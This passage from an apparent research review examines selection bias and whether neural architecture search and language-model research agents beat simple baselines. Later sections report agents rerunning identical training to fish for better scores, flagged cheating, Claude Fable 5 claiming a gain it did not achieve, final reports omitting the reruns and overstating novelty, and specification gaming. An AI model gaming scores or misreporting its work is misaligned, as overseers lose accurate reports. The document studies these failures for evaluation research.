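| Solver, but it can only remove parts | None | 75.4% |
| Greedy rule, one layer at a time | None | 70.7% |
| Largest parts that fit | None | 23.1% |
| Solver | 10 billion tokens | 79.7% |
| Random choice of trained parts | 10 billion tokens | 66.0% |
| Original model | – | 81.7% |

These gaps are far larger than any between search strategies on CIFAR-10. The greedy rule used the same damage scores as the solver, so its 7.7-point deficit comes from its selection method. The random result is a single figure with no spread, so it represents random sampling rather than random search.

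Random search with the same damage scores would be a stronger test, but simple arithmetic suggests it would still do much worse than the solver. Suppose each of 80 layers had a score drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with higher being better. A random model would then total about 40 out of 80, and the best of a million random models only about 53. A solver can approach the best option in every layer, as far as the limits allow. Random search is strong when only a few settings matter, as Shukla and colleagues note, but here dozens of layers matter.

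A stronger baseline would shrink every layer by the same amount and then train the result equally well. Bercovich and colleagues compared Puzzle with two other compression methods, neither of which shrank layers uniformly. Those methods kept 92% and 89% of the original model's accuracy, while Puzzle kept 99.5%. The researchers also mention that a variant of Puzzle that uses the same design in all layers kept 99.94% of a different model's accuracy while reducing it from 56 to 47 billion weights. That cut was milder, but the result leaves open how much choosing each layer's design separately adds.

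NVIDIA has kept using such searches. *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) applies Puzzle to a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each word. The search set how much capacity each expert layer kept, while people chose to leave the attention layers unchanged and shrink a third kind of layer uniformly. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes a search that reduced a model from 120 billion to 74 billion weights to meet a 24-gigabyte memory limit. This repeated use suggests that engineers find the method worthwhile, but it isn't a substitute for comparing the method with simpler rules.

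Full attention becomes very slow on long texts, so developers keep it in some layers and use faster substitutes in the rest. *DASH* (2026) searches for which layers should keep it, in minutes on one GPU. On RULER, a test of handling long texts, it consistently beat existing methods for selecting those layers. *Nemotron-Flash* (2025) instead compares finished models. Its searched model had at least 1.21% higher accuracy on commonsense reasoning than every rival with about 500 million weights. That helps someone choosing a model, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the search rather than from other differences between the models.

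### Recent comparisons with random search

Direct comparisons with random baselines from the past year give mixed results. *Neural Architecture Search of Time-to-First-Spike-Coded Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) describes a search for small networks that recognise emotions from people's eyes. The searched network beat ten randomly sampled ones. It also beat the best of 100 random candidates, chosen using the same shared weights as the search. This makes the second comparison a fairer test of the search strategy than those in most early studies. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, evolution only tied with random search.

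### Conditions under which search helped

For search to deliver real gains, candidates have to differ from each other by much more than repeated training runs of the same candidate do. When Bender and colleagues trained one phone network five times, its validation accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.16 points. Random architectures in their three search spaces had standard deviations of 0.8, 1.5 and 1.7 points, or five to ten times as much. Based on figures from Yang and colleagues, the same ratio is about two in the DARTS space on CIFAR-10, which leaves a search strategy little to exploit. The search for the Lion optimiser was at the other extreme, because good programs were very rare.

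The quick score also has to rank candidates reasonably well. On the NAS-Bench-101 table, searches that relied on shared weights usually did worse than the best of ten random draws, while evolution and the Neural Predictor, which used real training results, beat the best of 2,000. TuNAS shows that better-trained shared weights can help. It starts a search by training all the options together, then gradually moves to one at a time, so that none is left undertrained. Without this step, accuracy in the middle search space fell from 75.3% to 74.6%, a drop equal to a third of its lead over random search.

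Telling the best candidates apart remains hard. *Low-Rank Weight Sharing for Neural Architecture Search* reports that when five finalists for CIFAR-10 were trained separately, the one with the highest shared-weight score came third. In a second search, for networks that label every pixel of a street scene, the network that did best after separate training had ranked last of five by shared-weight score. Reserving some of the budget to train several finalists separately protects against such errors.

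The score must also measure what people want. The winning street-scene network beat its reference by 0.34 points on the main measure, averaged over types of object, but did 0.37 points worse on the hardest fifth of the images. Each network was fully trained only once, so both differences are uncertain. Bercovich and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they scored parts of a smaller language model by accuracy on half of the MMLU subjects. Accuracy on the other half rose from 64.9% to 66.2%, but the model's score on a conversation test fell from 8.06 to 7.57 out of ten.

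Search also gains most where existing designs fit the goal badly. Llama was not designed to run on a single chip, so Puzzle could remove a lot from it. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* includes a more controlled example, in which a search using 160 evaluations improved standard image networks on unfamiliar tasks. The error fell from 52.9% to 22.0% on tiled photographs and from 71.7% to 53.5% on images projected onto a sphere, but only from 40.7% to 40.2% on predicting the results of chess games.

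Search gained less when a language model had already designed a network for each task. Over ten seeds, a further search lowered the average error from 10.3% to 9.1% on the tiled photographs, from 47.4% to 45.2% on the spherical images and from 36.6% to 34.6% on chess. The average got slightly worse on the other three tasks. The search added 160 evaluations to those the language model had used, so part of the improvement may come from the larger budget. The three gains had p-values of 0.042, 0.014 and 0.005, and only the chess result would remain significant after a strict correction for six tests.

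## How much can picking the best of many noisy scores inflate a result?

A search usually reports its winner's score, which tends to reflect luck as well as quality. Every score contains some noise from the random seed, the choice of test examples or, with language models, random variation in the answers. Picking the highest of many noisy scores creates an upward error called selection bias, even if each score is right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described the same problem for decisions in general. People who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85.

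### The size of the bias

Write the observed score of candidate *i* as

$$x_i = q_i + e_i$$

where *q* is its true quality, meaning the average score it would get over many fresh tests, and *e* is noise. Assume that quality and noise both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, with standard deviations *σ*<sub>q</sub> and *σ*<sub>e</sub>, that all scores are equally noisy, and that everything is independent. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of

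$$\sigma = \sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Let *m*(*N*) be the average of the highest of *N* draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The winner's observed lead over the average candidate is then *m*(*N*) × *σ* on average. No simple exact formula for *m*(*N*) exists, but Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a close approximation:

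$$m(N) \approx (0.2069 \ln(\ln N) + 0.942)^4$$

For 150 candidates this gives 2.65, which agrees with the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The table gives 1.54 for ten candidates, so a search with ten has more than half the lead of a search with 150.

Part of this lead is real. The share that should survive a fresh test is the true variance divided by the total variance:

$$r = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

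The winner's expected lead on a fresh test is therefore *r* × *m*(*N*) × *σ*. If all candidates are equally good, *r* is zero and the whole lead is luck. If they differ a lot and the noise is small, *r* is close to 1 and nearly all of the lead remains. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calls *r* the reliability of the scores. It equals the correlation between two independent rounds of scoring, because the rounds share only the candidates' true quality. Researchers can estimate it by scoring a sample of candidates twice.

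Choosing the top scorer is still sensible under these assumptions, since shrinking every lead by the same factor leaves the order unchanged, but the claimed gain is inflated. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that some researchers compare the winner's score with the true value of the best candidate instead of the winner's true value. That comparison gives a smaller bias because the winner's true value may be lower than the best candidate's.

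*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested the formula on language models that rewrote their own instructions. Hu and Tang picked the rewrite in each batch that scored best on a small set of test items, then scored it again on other items. Across nine settings and sets of 8 to 256 items, the share of the winner's lead that remained on the other items differed from the formula's prediction by 6 percentage points on average. With sets of 16 items, that share ranged from 1 to 51 per cent. The formula predicted too large a share when a few rewrites were disastrous, because these widen the spread of quality without making the good rewrites easier to tell apart.

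### An image example

The random CIFAR-10 architectures of Yang and colleagues had a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.23 points, including training noise, and their rankings under two seeds agreed at Kendall's *τ* of 0.48. For normally distributed scores, an ordinary correlation follows from *τ*:

$$r = \sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2} \times 0.48\right) \approx 0.68$$

The best of 150 such architectures should score 2.65 × 0.23 = 0.61 points above average. After retraining, its lead should shrink to 0.68 × 0.61, or about 0.42 points. So about 0.19 points of the original lead, nearly a third, is due to luck.

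Two other figures from the same study allow a rough check. A correlation of 0.68 implies that changing the seed changes accuracy by about 0.15 points on average, and Yang and colleagues measured 0.13. If we use their measured change instead of the rank correlation, about 0.46 points of the lead would remain. The formula also predicts that the best of their 214 architectures would be 0.64 points above average, but it was 0.53 points above. Chance could explain that difference. The distribution was also lopsided, with the worst architecture 0.85 points below average, so assuming a normal distribution probably overstates the top scores a little.

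The estimate accounts only for chance differences between random seeds. Both rounds of training used the same test images, so the winner might keep less of its lead on new images.

### A safety example

Suppose a research agent proposes 150 ways to make a model safer, and none of them has any effect on average. The benchmark has 200 prompts, each answer counts as either safe or unsafe, and the true score is 50% with or without the new methods. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard deviation of such a score *s* on *n* independent questions:

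$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 3.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

The best of the 150 methods will appear about 9 points better than the starting model, purely by luck. Safety studies sometimes report the headroom closed, which is how much of the distance from the starting score to a perfect score a method covers. Here that distance is 50 points, so the winning method would appear to close 19% of the headroom even if it were useless. This false gain would vary between searches, but it would almost always be at least 6 points.

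These numbers resemble those in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), where a winner was the best of roughly 150 scored methods and benchmarks averaged about 200 examples. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that picking the maximum biased their result upwards. But they scored each method on three to five benchmarks, which makes luck less of a problem. The table shows how this and other changes affect the example.

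| How the 150 useless methods are scored | Standard deviation of the relevant noise | Average false gain of the winner | Headroom apparently closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One benchmark of 200 prompts | 3.5 points | 9.4 points | 19% |
| One benchmark, with half the noise variance shared by all methods | 2.5 points | 6.6 points | 13% |
| Average of four independent benchmarks of 200 prompts | 1.8 points | 4.7 points | 9% |
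| Winner scored again on 200 fresh prompts | 3.5 points | 0 | 0% |

Averaging four benchmarks halves the noise, and so halves the bias. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used a stricter rule, the geometric mean of the headroom closed on each benchmark. This score drops to zero if a method fails to improve on even one of them. About one useless method in 16 would beat the starting score on all four by luck, or about nine of the 150. The best geometric mean cannot exceed the best ordinary average, so the false gain would be smaller than in the table.

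Scoring only the winner on 200 new prompts removes the bias completely, although that score still has a sampling error of 3.5 points in either direction. With a longer benchmark instead, the agent would have to score every method on about 17,500 prompts to reduce the bias to one point.

Measuring gains as the share of headroom closed can exaggerate luck when the starting model already does well. At a true score of 90%, the noise falls to 2.1 points, but only ten points of headroom remain. The best of 150 useless methods would appear to close about half of that headroom. Excluding benchmarks on which the starting model scored 90% or more, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner did, reduces this problem.

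### Correlated candidates and repeated submissions

All the methods usually answer the same prompts. If the benchmark happens to contain many easy prompts, every score rises and no method gets an advantage. Only noise that differs between methods adds to the winner's lead over the average. In the experiments by Hu and Tang, such noise made up 44 to 60 per cent of the noise variance in the measured gains. Shared noise can still distort a gain over the starting model, for example if the starting model scores below its true level by chance.

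Related prompts make a score noisier. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times as large as the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. A safety benchmark with 200 prompts generated from a few templates could have the same problem.

The methods may also be near copies of one another. This leaves fewer separate chances to get lucky, but the bias falls more slowly than the number of distinct methods. If the 150 methods in the safety example amounted to only ten distinct ones, luck would still add about 5 points to the winner's score.

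Repeated submissions have the opposite effect, because *N* counts scored attempts, not different ideas. If the model's answers or the grading vary at random, an agent can resubmit an unchanged model and hope for a higher score. Suppose the chance of a safe answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts. By Miller's calculation, two thirds of the noise variance then comes from random variation in the answers. On a 200-prompt benchmark, the best of ten submissions of the same model would average more than 4 points above its true score on those prompts. Averaging the ten scores instead would give a more accurate measurement than a single submission.

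Some agents rerun the same model in the hope of a better score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of these involved such reruns. They excluded the cases they found, and only one of the 39 had reached the top three on its leaderboard.

### Choices made after seeing results

The formula covers a single round of scoring all the candidates and picking one. A research agent sees each result before deciding what to try next, and often reuses the same test items. Hu and Tang studied this in language models that improved their own instructions over 20 rounds, with four proposals per round. With 16 reused items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on separate items. With 256 reused items, it was 1 to 5 points higher.

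Over several rounds, luck inflates the result by less than the sum of the one-round effects, because once a lucky candidate leads, a new one has to beat its inflated score. In these runs, with 16 items, a change accepted after an earlier success overstated its gain by 5.2 points on average, while the one-round model predicted 9.7. Having to beat an inflated score can also make the search reject real improvements, though Hu and Tang could not establish how often that happened.

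They also measured the bias in GEPA, a published program for improving prompts. With 16 validation items, its scores implied a gain of 38.8 points on a question-sorting task, but the real gain was 19.2. On a task about banking questions, the implied gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2. GEPA uses these scores to choose prompts, but its developers' published results come from separate test sets.

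In the self-improvement runs, Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 items that the search had not used. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. An error of 5.7 points could still hide a small gain, and they estimated that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

The fresh test must not be used for selection. Chen, Wen and Kirchner kept one benchmark hidden from the agents but used it to choose among the top three methods for further tests. If those three were equally good and the benchmark had 200 yes-or-no prompts, this choice alone could add about 3 points to the winner's score. They therefore treated Petri, an automated audit that holds conversations with the model, as the final test and selected nothing on it. When fresh items are scarce, one pool can be split repeatedly and used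 for both selection and scoring. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly splits a separate pool of items in two, uses one part to weight the shortlisted candidates and the other to score them, and averages the results. This estimates how well the selection rule performs on new items, which may differ from how well the top candidate performs.

The Petri results also suggest that leaderboard rank is a poor guide to small differences between methods. On deception, the winning method scored 5.7 in the audit and a method near the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, where lower is safer. That difference was well within the margin of error, while both methods were clearly safer than the untrained model, which scored 7.5. Luck in the ranking could explain the similar scores, but so could limits on how safe such small models can become.

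### What a fresh test cannot fix

A fresh test removes the luck of selection, but not the advantage a new network gets from being compared with a poorly trained baseline. If someone trained the new network with the best protocol that Yang and colleagues tried and the baseline with the simplest, the resulting gap of about three points would reappear with every new seed and set of images. Repeating the test would then make people more confident in an exaggerated estimate of the new architecture's merit. The gap would also be about 15 times as large as the 0.19 points that came from luck in the image example.

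A method can also fit the peculiarities of one benchmark. Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran a search on a single test of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing. After retraining, the winner closed 70.9% of the headroom on that test, far more than luck would produce in the safety example. On two other prompt-injection tests it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that it made the model worse. More prompts from the original test would probably have confirmed the large gain, and its narrowness became visible only on a different kind of test.

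If a model trained with a safety method still outscores the untrained model on fresh prompts, the method has probably improved the model's behaviour on prompts of that kind. Showing that it also beats an equally tuned ordinary method requires scoring the best version of each on the same fresh prompts.

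## Do language-model research agents beat simple baselines?

Random search was a fair test of early NAS strategies because it drew from the same search space. Nobody has defined such a space for research agents. An agent can write almost any program, and nearly all programs are useless, so sampling them uniformly at random would be a hopeless baseline, as it was in the search that produced Lion. Beating that baseline would show little more than that the agent's language model can program.

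### Sampling from the same model

The closest counterpart of random search is to give the agent's language model the same prompt many times, score every answer and keep the best. Each answer draws on what the model learned in training, such as published methods and sensible default settings, but not on the scores of earlier answers. If the agent and this baseline get the same budget, the difference between their best scores is what the agent's search procedure adds.

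The language model's habits narrow the range of candidates, as the hand-built search space did in NAS. A good model rarely proposes a terrible candidate, so its designs may be strong before any search begins. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, the language model's starting design already beat the best published baseline on ten tasks. Anyone who compared only the final network with published ones would wrongly credit the search with that initial lead. The model improved its designs quickly on a small budget, but it levelled off sooner than architecture search did.

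### Evolutionary pipelines against repeated sampling

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, ran this control on pipelines in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, using the good ones as starting points for new ones. The best-known pipeline, AlphaEvolve, is closed, so they tested a similar open one, ShinkaEvolve, from Sakana AI. Risi works at Sakana AI and Gideoni had been an intern there, so they had no obvious motive to make ShinkaEvolve look bad.

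They compared it with two baselines:

- Independent sampling asks the model for up to 2,000 programs and keeps the best.
- Conditioned sampling asks for 20 programs, then for 20 more, and shows the model three programs from the previous round with their scores. It picks those three at random from the programs that ran successfully, with no preference for high scores. After ten rounds it starts again from scratch.

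The main test used nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve study. In one, a program has to fit 26 circles into a square without overlap and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for Gemini 2.5 models, and all used the same prompt, which contained little expert advice. The table also lists the best results known before AlphaEvolve.

| Problem | Better | Earlier record | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling |
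|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.5098 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.88922 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.14465 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
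| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | lower | 12.890 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.036 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | higher | 592 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.634 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on five. Conditioned sampling won on four, tied on two and lost on three. So independent sampling was somewhat worse than ShinkaEvolve on these problems, and conditioned sampling was about as good.

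ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 each time. In a separate test with the same plain prompt, it found its best circle packing in only one of three runs, so another run could have changed several rows of the table. The results show no sign that ShinkaEvolve's extra components helped at this budget, but a modest benefit is still possible.

Independent sampling makes it easy to estimate what a smaller budget would have bought. Suppose *c* of *n* sampled programs reach a rival's score. The chance that *k* of the programs, drawn at random, include at least one of them is

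$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If 5 of 2,000 programs reach the score, for example, there is about a 76 per cent chance that at least one of 500 programs would have reached it. Using this formula and a similar one for conditioned sampling, Gideoni and colleagues found that both baselines compared well with ShinkaEvolve at budgets below $20 too. The baselines took one to three hours per problem and ShinkaEvolve took about ten, because the baselines can test many programs at once.

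ShinkaEvolve and conditioned sampling each improved on the earlier record for four of the nine problems, and independent sampling did so for two. On the kissing number, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one, all three fell far short of the earlier record of 592. AlphaEvolve improved all nine records, probably with a much larger budget and more expert knowledge. Gideoni and colleagues expect their finding to hold at larger budgets, and point to later work on proving theorems in which a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve. But they did not test whether a larger budget would let their own baselines match AlphaEvolve on these nine problems.

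Gideoni and colleagues found a similar pattern in two other areas. On ten optimisation problems from programming contests, with 50 programs per method, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. On ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, conditioned sampling beat AIDE, a pipeline built for such competitions, on six, while independent sampling matched or beat AIDE on only two. Almost no program for the machine-learning competitions ran on the first attempt, so the researchers let both baselines repair crashes before scoring. Error messages and earlier programs therefore seem to help on such tasks, while elaborate rules for choosing which program to build on seem to add little.

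### The problem's formulation mattered more than the search

In the uncertainty inequality problem, the task is to build a function that makes a certain quantity as small as possible. The usual formulation builds the function from four terms, and with it all three methods lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 but no further. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors, and all three methods reached 0.3482. Changing the formulation lowered the bound by 0.0039, about 20 times as much as searching within the old one.

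Conversely, when they limited the circles to a radius of 0.1, all three methods found the same, worse packing. As in NAS, the search space limited how good the result could be, and the search strategy made little difference once a method reached that limit. People wrote the formulation here, so they deserve the credit for the larger gain, but a research agent would deserve it if it thought of such a reformulation itself.

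Prompts can also carry human knowledge. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes hints, such as putting larger circles near the centre. With these hints, it found its best packing in all three runs. Both baselines did worse with the same hints than without them, reaching only 2.626 and 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the hints corrected mistakes typical of ShinkaEvolve. A fair comparison therefore requires giving every method the same prompt, but that isn't enough if the prompt was written with one method in mind.

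### When noisy scores choose the winner

Gideoni and colleagues also tested searches for agent scaffolds, which are fixed procedures for calling a language model, for example to solve a problem, check the solution and then answer. They used ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and an older pipeline called ADAS to search for scaffolds that would help a small model with questions from AIME, a mathematics contest. They scored each scaffold three times on the 30 questions from 2024 and tested the best one from each search on the 30 from 2025.

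Accuracy fell by more than 10 per cent between the two sets for all three methods. The 2025 questions are probably harder, but that explains only part of the fall. Accuracy fell by only about 5 per cent with majority voting, which takes the most common of the model's five or ten answers to the same question. Majority voting also beat every searched scaffold on the 2025 questions.

Selection bias explained much of the rest. When Gideoni and colleagues scored the winning scaffolds ten times, the scaffolds were less accurate on the 2024 questions than they had been during the searches, and the differences between the methods shrank. In a single test of each, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold would beat the one from independent sampling with probability 0.49.

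Scoring every scaffold more often would be expensive. To bring the standard deviation of the accuracy down to 0.5 percentage points, each question would need more than 60 repetitions, over 20 times the usual cost. Gideoni and colleagues propose an evaluation cascade instead:

1. Score every scaffold on a small set of questions.
2. Take the top 20 per cent and score them again with many more repetitions.
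3. Choose the winner using these more reliable scores.

They estimate that this costs half as much as using the larger set for every scaffold. A good scaffold with an unlucky first score can still drop out, so the share that advances to the second step should not be too small.

They also suggest choosing by the probability of dominance rather than the average score. For scaffolds *A*₁ to *A*<sub>M</sub>, draw one of the recorded scores of each at random. The probability of dominance of *A*₁ is

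$$P(A_1 > A_2, A_3, \ldots, A_M)$$

which is the chance that *A*₁ has the highest score in such a draw, with ties shared equally. Suppose one scaffold always scores 20%, and another scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% the tenth time. The erratic scaffold has the higher average, at 20.8%, but the steady one wins 90 per cent of the comparisons. The measure ignores how large each win or loss is, so it suits a user who wants to be right most often. It would be a poor guide if rare failures were very costly.

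With both remedies, independent sampling found a better scaffold than any earlier search had, and the improvement held on the 2025 questions. The scaffold performed about as well as a majority vote over ten answers, which a person can write in a few lines of code.

### Agents against classical tuning methods

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares a research agent with the tuning methods that people used before language models. The agent runs in autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It edits the training code of a language model with about 50 million weights, trains the model for five minutes and builds on the best version so far. The score is in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

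They ran nine methods for 24 hours of GPU time each, with three seeds. Most of the methods could change only 14 settings, such as the learning rates and the number of layers, within ranges that people had chosen. One agent could rewrite any part of the training code. The classical methods included random search and two that learn from past trials:

- TPE estimates which settings are more common among good trials than among bad ones, and proposes more like them.
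- CMA-ES draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the better results.

The table shows the average best score with its standard deviation over the three seeds, and the share of trials that failed because they ran out of memory.

| Method | What it can change | Bits per byte | Memory failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 0.991 | – |
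| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | all training code | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | all training code | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Hybrid of CMA-ES and Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |

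The agent that could change only the 14 settings did worse than random search. It made very small changes from one trial to the next, which avoided memory failures but kept the settings close to their starting values. It ran on a mid-sized open model, so a stronger model might do better.

Letting the agent edit the code helped a great deal. With Opus 4.6, the code-editing agent beat random search by 0.0103, about five standard errors. It effectively tied with TPE, trailing by 0.0002, a tenth of a standard error, although Ferreira and colleagues write that it "still falls short". A tie is a modest result for the agent, since TPE dates from 2011 and has no built-in knowledge of language models. The comparison also favours the agents by leaving out the time the language models took to write their proposals. But TPE had an advantage too, because people had given it a short list of settings and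 sensible ranges, while the code-editing agent had to work out what to change.

In the hybrid, CMA-ES proposes settings for every trial. On about 30 per cent of trials, the language model also receives the current distribution and recent results, and may replace the proposal. In one successful trial, the model changed a batch size of 61 to 64, which suits the hardware better, and chose a form of attention that saves memory. CMA-ES starts without this kind of information.

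The hybrid's lead of 0.0029 over TPE is about 2.2 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive with three seeds each. The hybrid also did not need a strong model. It reached 0.9744 over two seeds with a model of only 0.8 billion weights, used on 10 per cent of trials. When a 27-billion-weight model controlled 80 per cent of trials, the score was 0.9902, worse than random search.

All these results come from a single task. Ferreira and colleagues developed the hybrid, and one of them, Frank Hutter, co-developed a classical method in the comparison, so they had some stake in the outcome. They also did not ask the same language model for many independent code edits, so the tie with TPE doesn't show whether the code-editing agent benefited from its earlier trials.

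*What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) describes a design that separates the effect of an agent's architecture changes from the effect of its tuning of training settings. One agent may change any part of a model's training code. A second agent uses the same language model and the same loop of about 100 five-minute experiments, but may change only training settings. The difference between their results measures how much the architecture changes add. A third group of runs draws architectures at random.

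### An agent that beat random search

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) reports a clearer win for agents. Two agents, running on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 10,469 experiments in 27 days to find a model that detects collisions in dashcam videos. They chose among six pre-trained networks for extracting features from the video, five ways of combining the features over time, and many training settings. The score is average precision, which measures how well the model ranks clips with collisions above other clips, with 1 being perfect.

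| Source of the configurations | Best after 50 trials | After 100 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random draws from the whole space | 0.9648 | 0.9751 | – |
| Agents, in the order they worked | 0.9852 | 0.9852 | 0.9901 |
| Agents' configurations in random order | 0.9876 | 0.9897 | 0.9944 |

After 50 trials the agents led random search by 0.020. But Li began counting the agents' trials only after fixing the last of four bugs, and by then the agents had run more than 7,000 experiments. The bugs had affected many of these experiments, but the agents had still learned from them that one feature network, V-JEPA 2, was much better than the rest. Random search started without that knowledge, and only about eight of its first 50 draws would have used V-JEPA 2. Random search restricted to V-JEPA 2 would have been a fairer baseline for this comparison.

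In the last row of the table, trying the agents' configurations in a random order found good ones faster than the agents had. This doesn't prove that the agents' strategy was worthless, because the random order mixes in configurations that they proposed late, after learning from thousands of results. Asking the same two models for 50 configurations without showing them any results would separate their prior knowledge from their learning. Li's comparison shows only that prior knowledge and learning together beat uniform random draws.

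The size of the lead is also doubtful. Li reports a best validation score of 0.9245 for the whole campaign, which conflicts with the scores of 0.96 to 0.99 in the comparison. Li also built the software that ran the agents, and the experiment covers one task. People, not the agents, found the bugs that had silently spoiled about 9,000 of the experiments.

### Agents against published human methods

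Two further studies set agents the harder test of improving on methods published by human researchers. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five well-received papers from 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code, leaving the data, the scoring and the baselines. An agent running on GPT-5 then had 12 hours and $10 of model use to invent a better method, with three runs per paper.

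Only one of the 15 runs beat the older methods. That run, which worked on explaining the predictions of time-series models, also beat the method from the paper. Garikaparthi and colleagues report an 11.5 per cent improvement over the best older method, but this is the average of a 31 per cent gain on one measure (0.589 against 0.448) and an 8 per cent loss on the other (0.525 against 0.573).

Progress usually stopped after about nine hours, and resuming the best run for each paper with another 12 hours and $10 brought no improvement, so lack of time was not the main problem. The agent also still scored below the older methods when Garikaparthi and colleagues told it the central idea of the missing method, so the problem was not only a lack of ideas. In one case the idea was to train on artificially generated experience. The agent understood this, but its generator never produced any. Claude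 Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex had similar difficulties.

The agent's ideas were also repetitive. In more than 20 runs on one of the papers, it proposed the same basic combination every time under different names. When repeated sampling is the baseline, 20 samples from one model may therefore contain far fewer than 20 different ideas. A search procedure could improve on that baseline by forcing more variety.

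Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested newer models with a much larger budget. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), it gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model. It compared the results with SDPO, a recent human technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither Claude Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had seen SDPO, and neither had internet access.

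Judged generously, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain over a strong existing method. But it slowed training, and at equal training time the figure fell to 15 per cent. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, although the model claimed one. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both reports also made the techniques sound newer than they were.

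GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out later, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra scored highest of all by partly rebuilding SDPO without naming it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and stopped after several bad results. Both still fell short of the published score, consistent with ResearchGym's finding that agents struggle to make an idea work even when they already have it.

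These comparisons are demanding in that they measure agents against published methods, which succeeded where many unpublished human attempts failed. An average human attempt with the same budget might also fall well short of SDPO, or fail to beat the older methods in 14 cases out of 15. Still, the results show that a single agent run is unlikely to match the best recent human work on such tasks.

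Newer models have had some success where the goal is narrower and the score is quick to measure. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* tested whether Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could beat the best existing method for training a network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as fast as possible on one GPU. Fable 5 reached the state of the art but also stood out for specification gaming, which means satisfying the stated goal while missing its purpose. The AI company Prime Intellect also found large differences between recent models when it gave them a research task without internet access. The better models chose more useful experiments and read noisy results more carefully. But no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ingredients all resembled published ones.

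## What have AI agents' gains on safety metrics been compared with?

In the largest study of research agents working on safety, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had automated alignment researchers (AARs) try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open language models. They compared the results with the starting models, with ideas from human researchers and, in a separate experiment, with Anthropic's own alignment training. They did not compare them with an equally tuned published method or with independent sampling from the same model.

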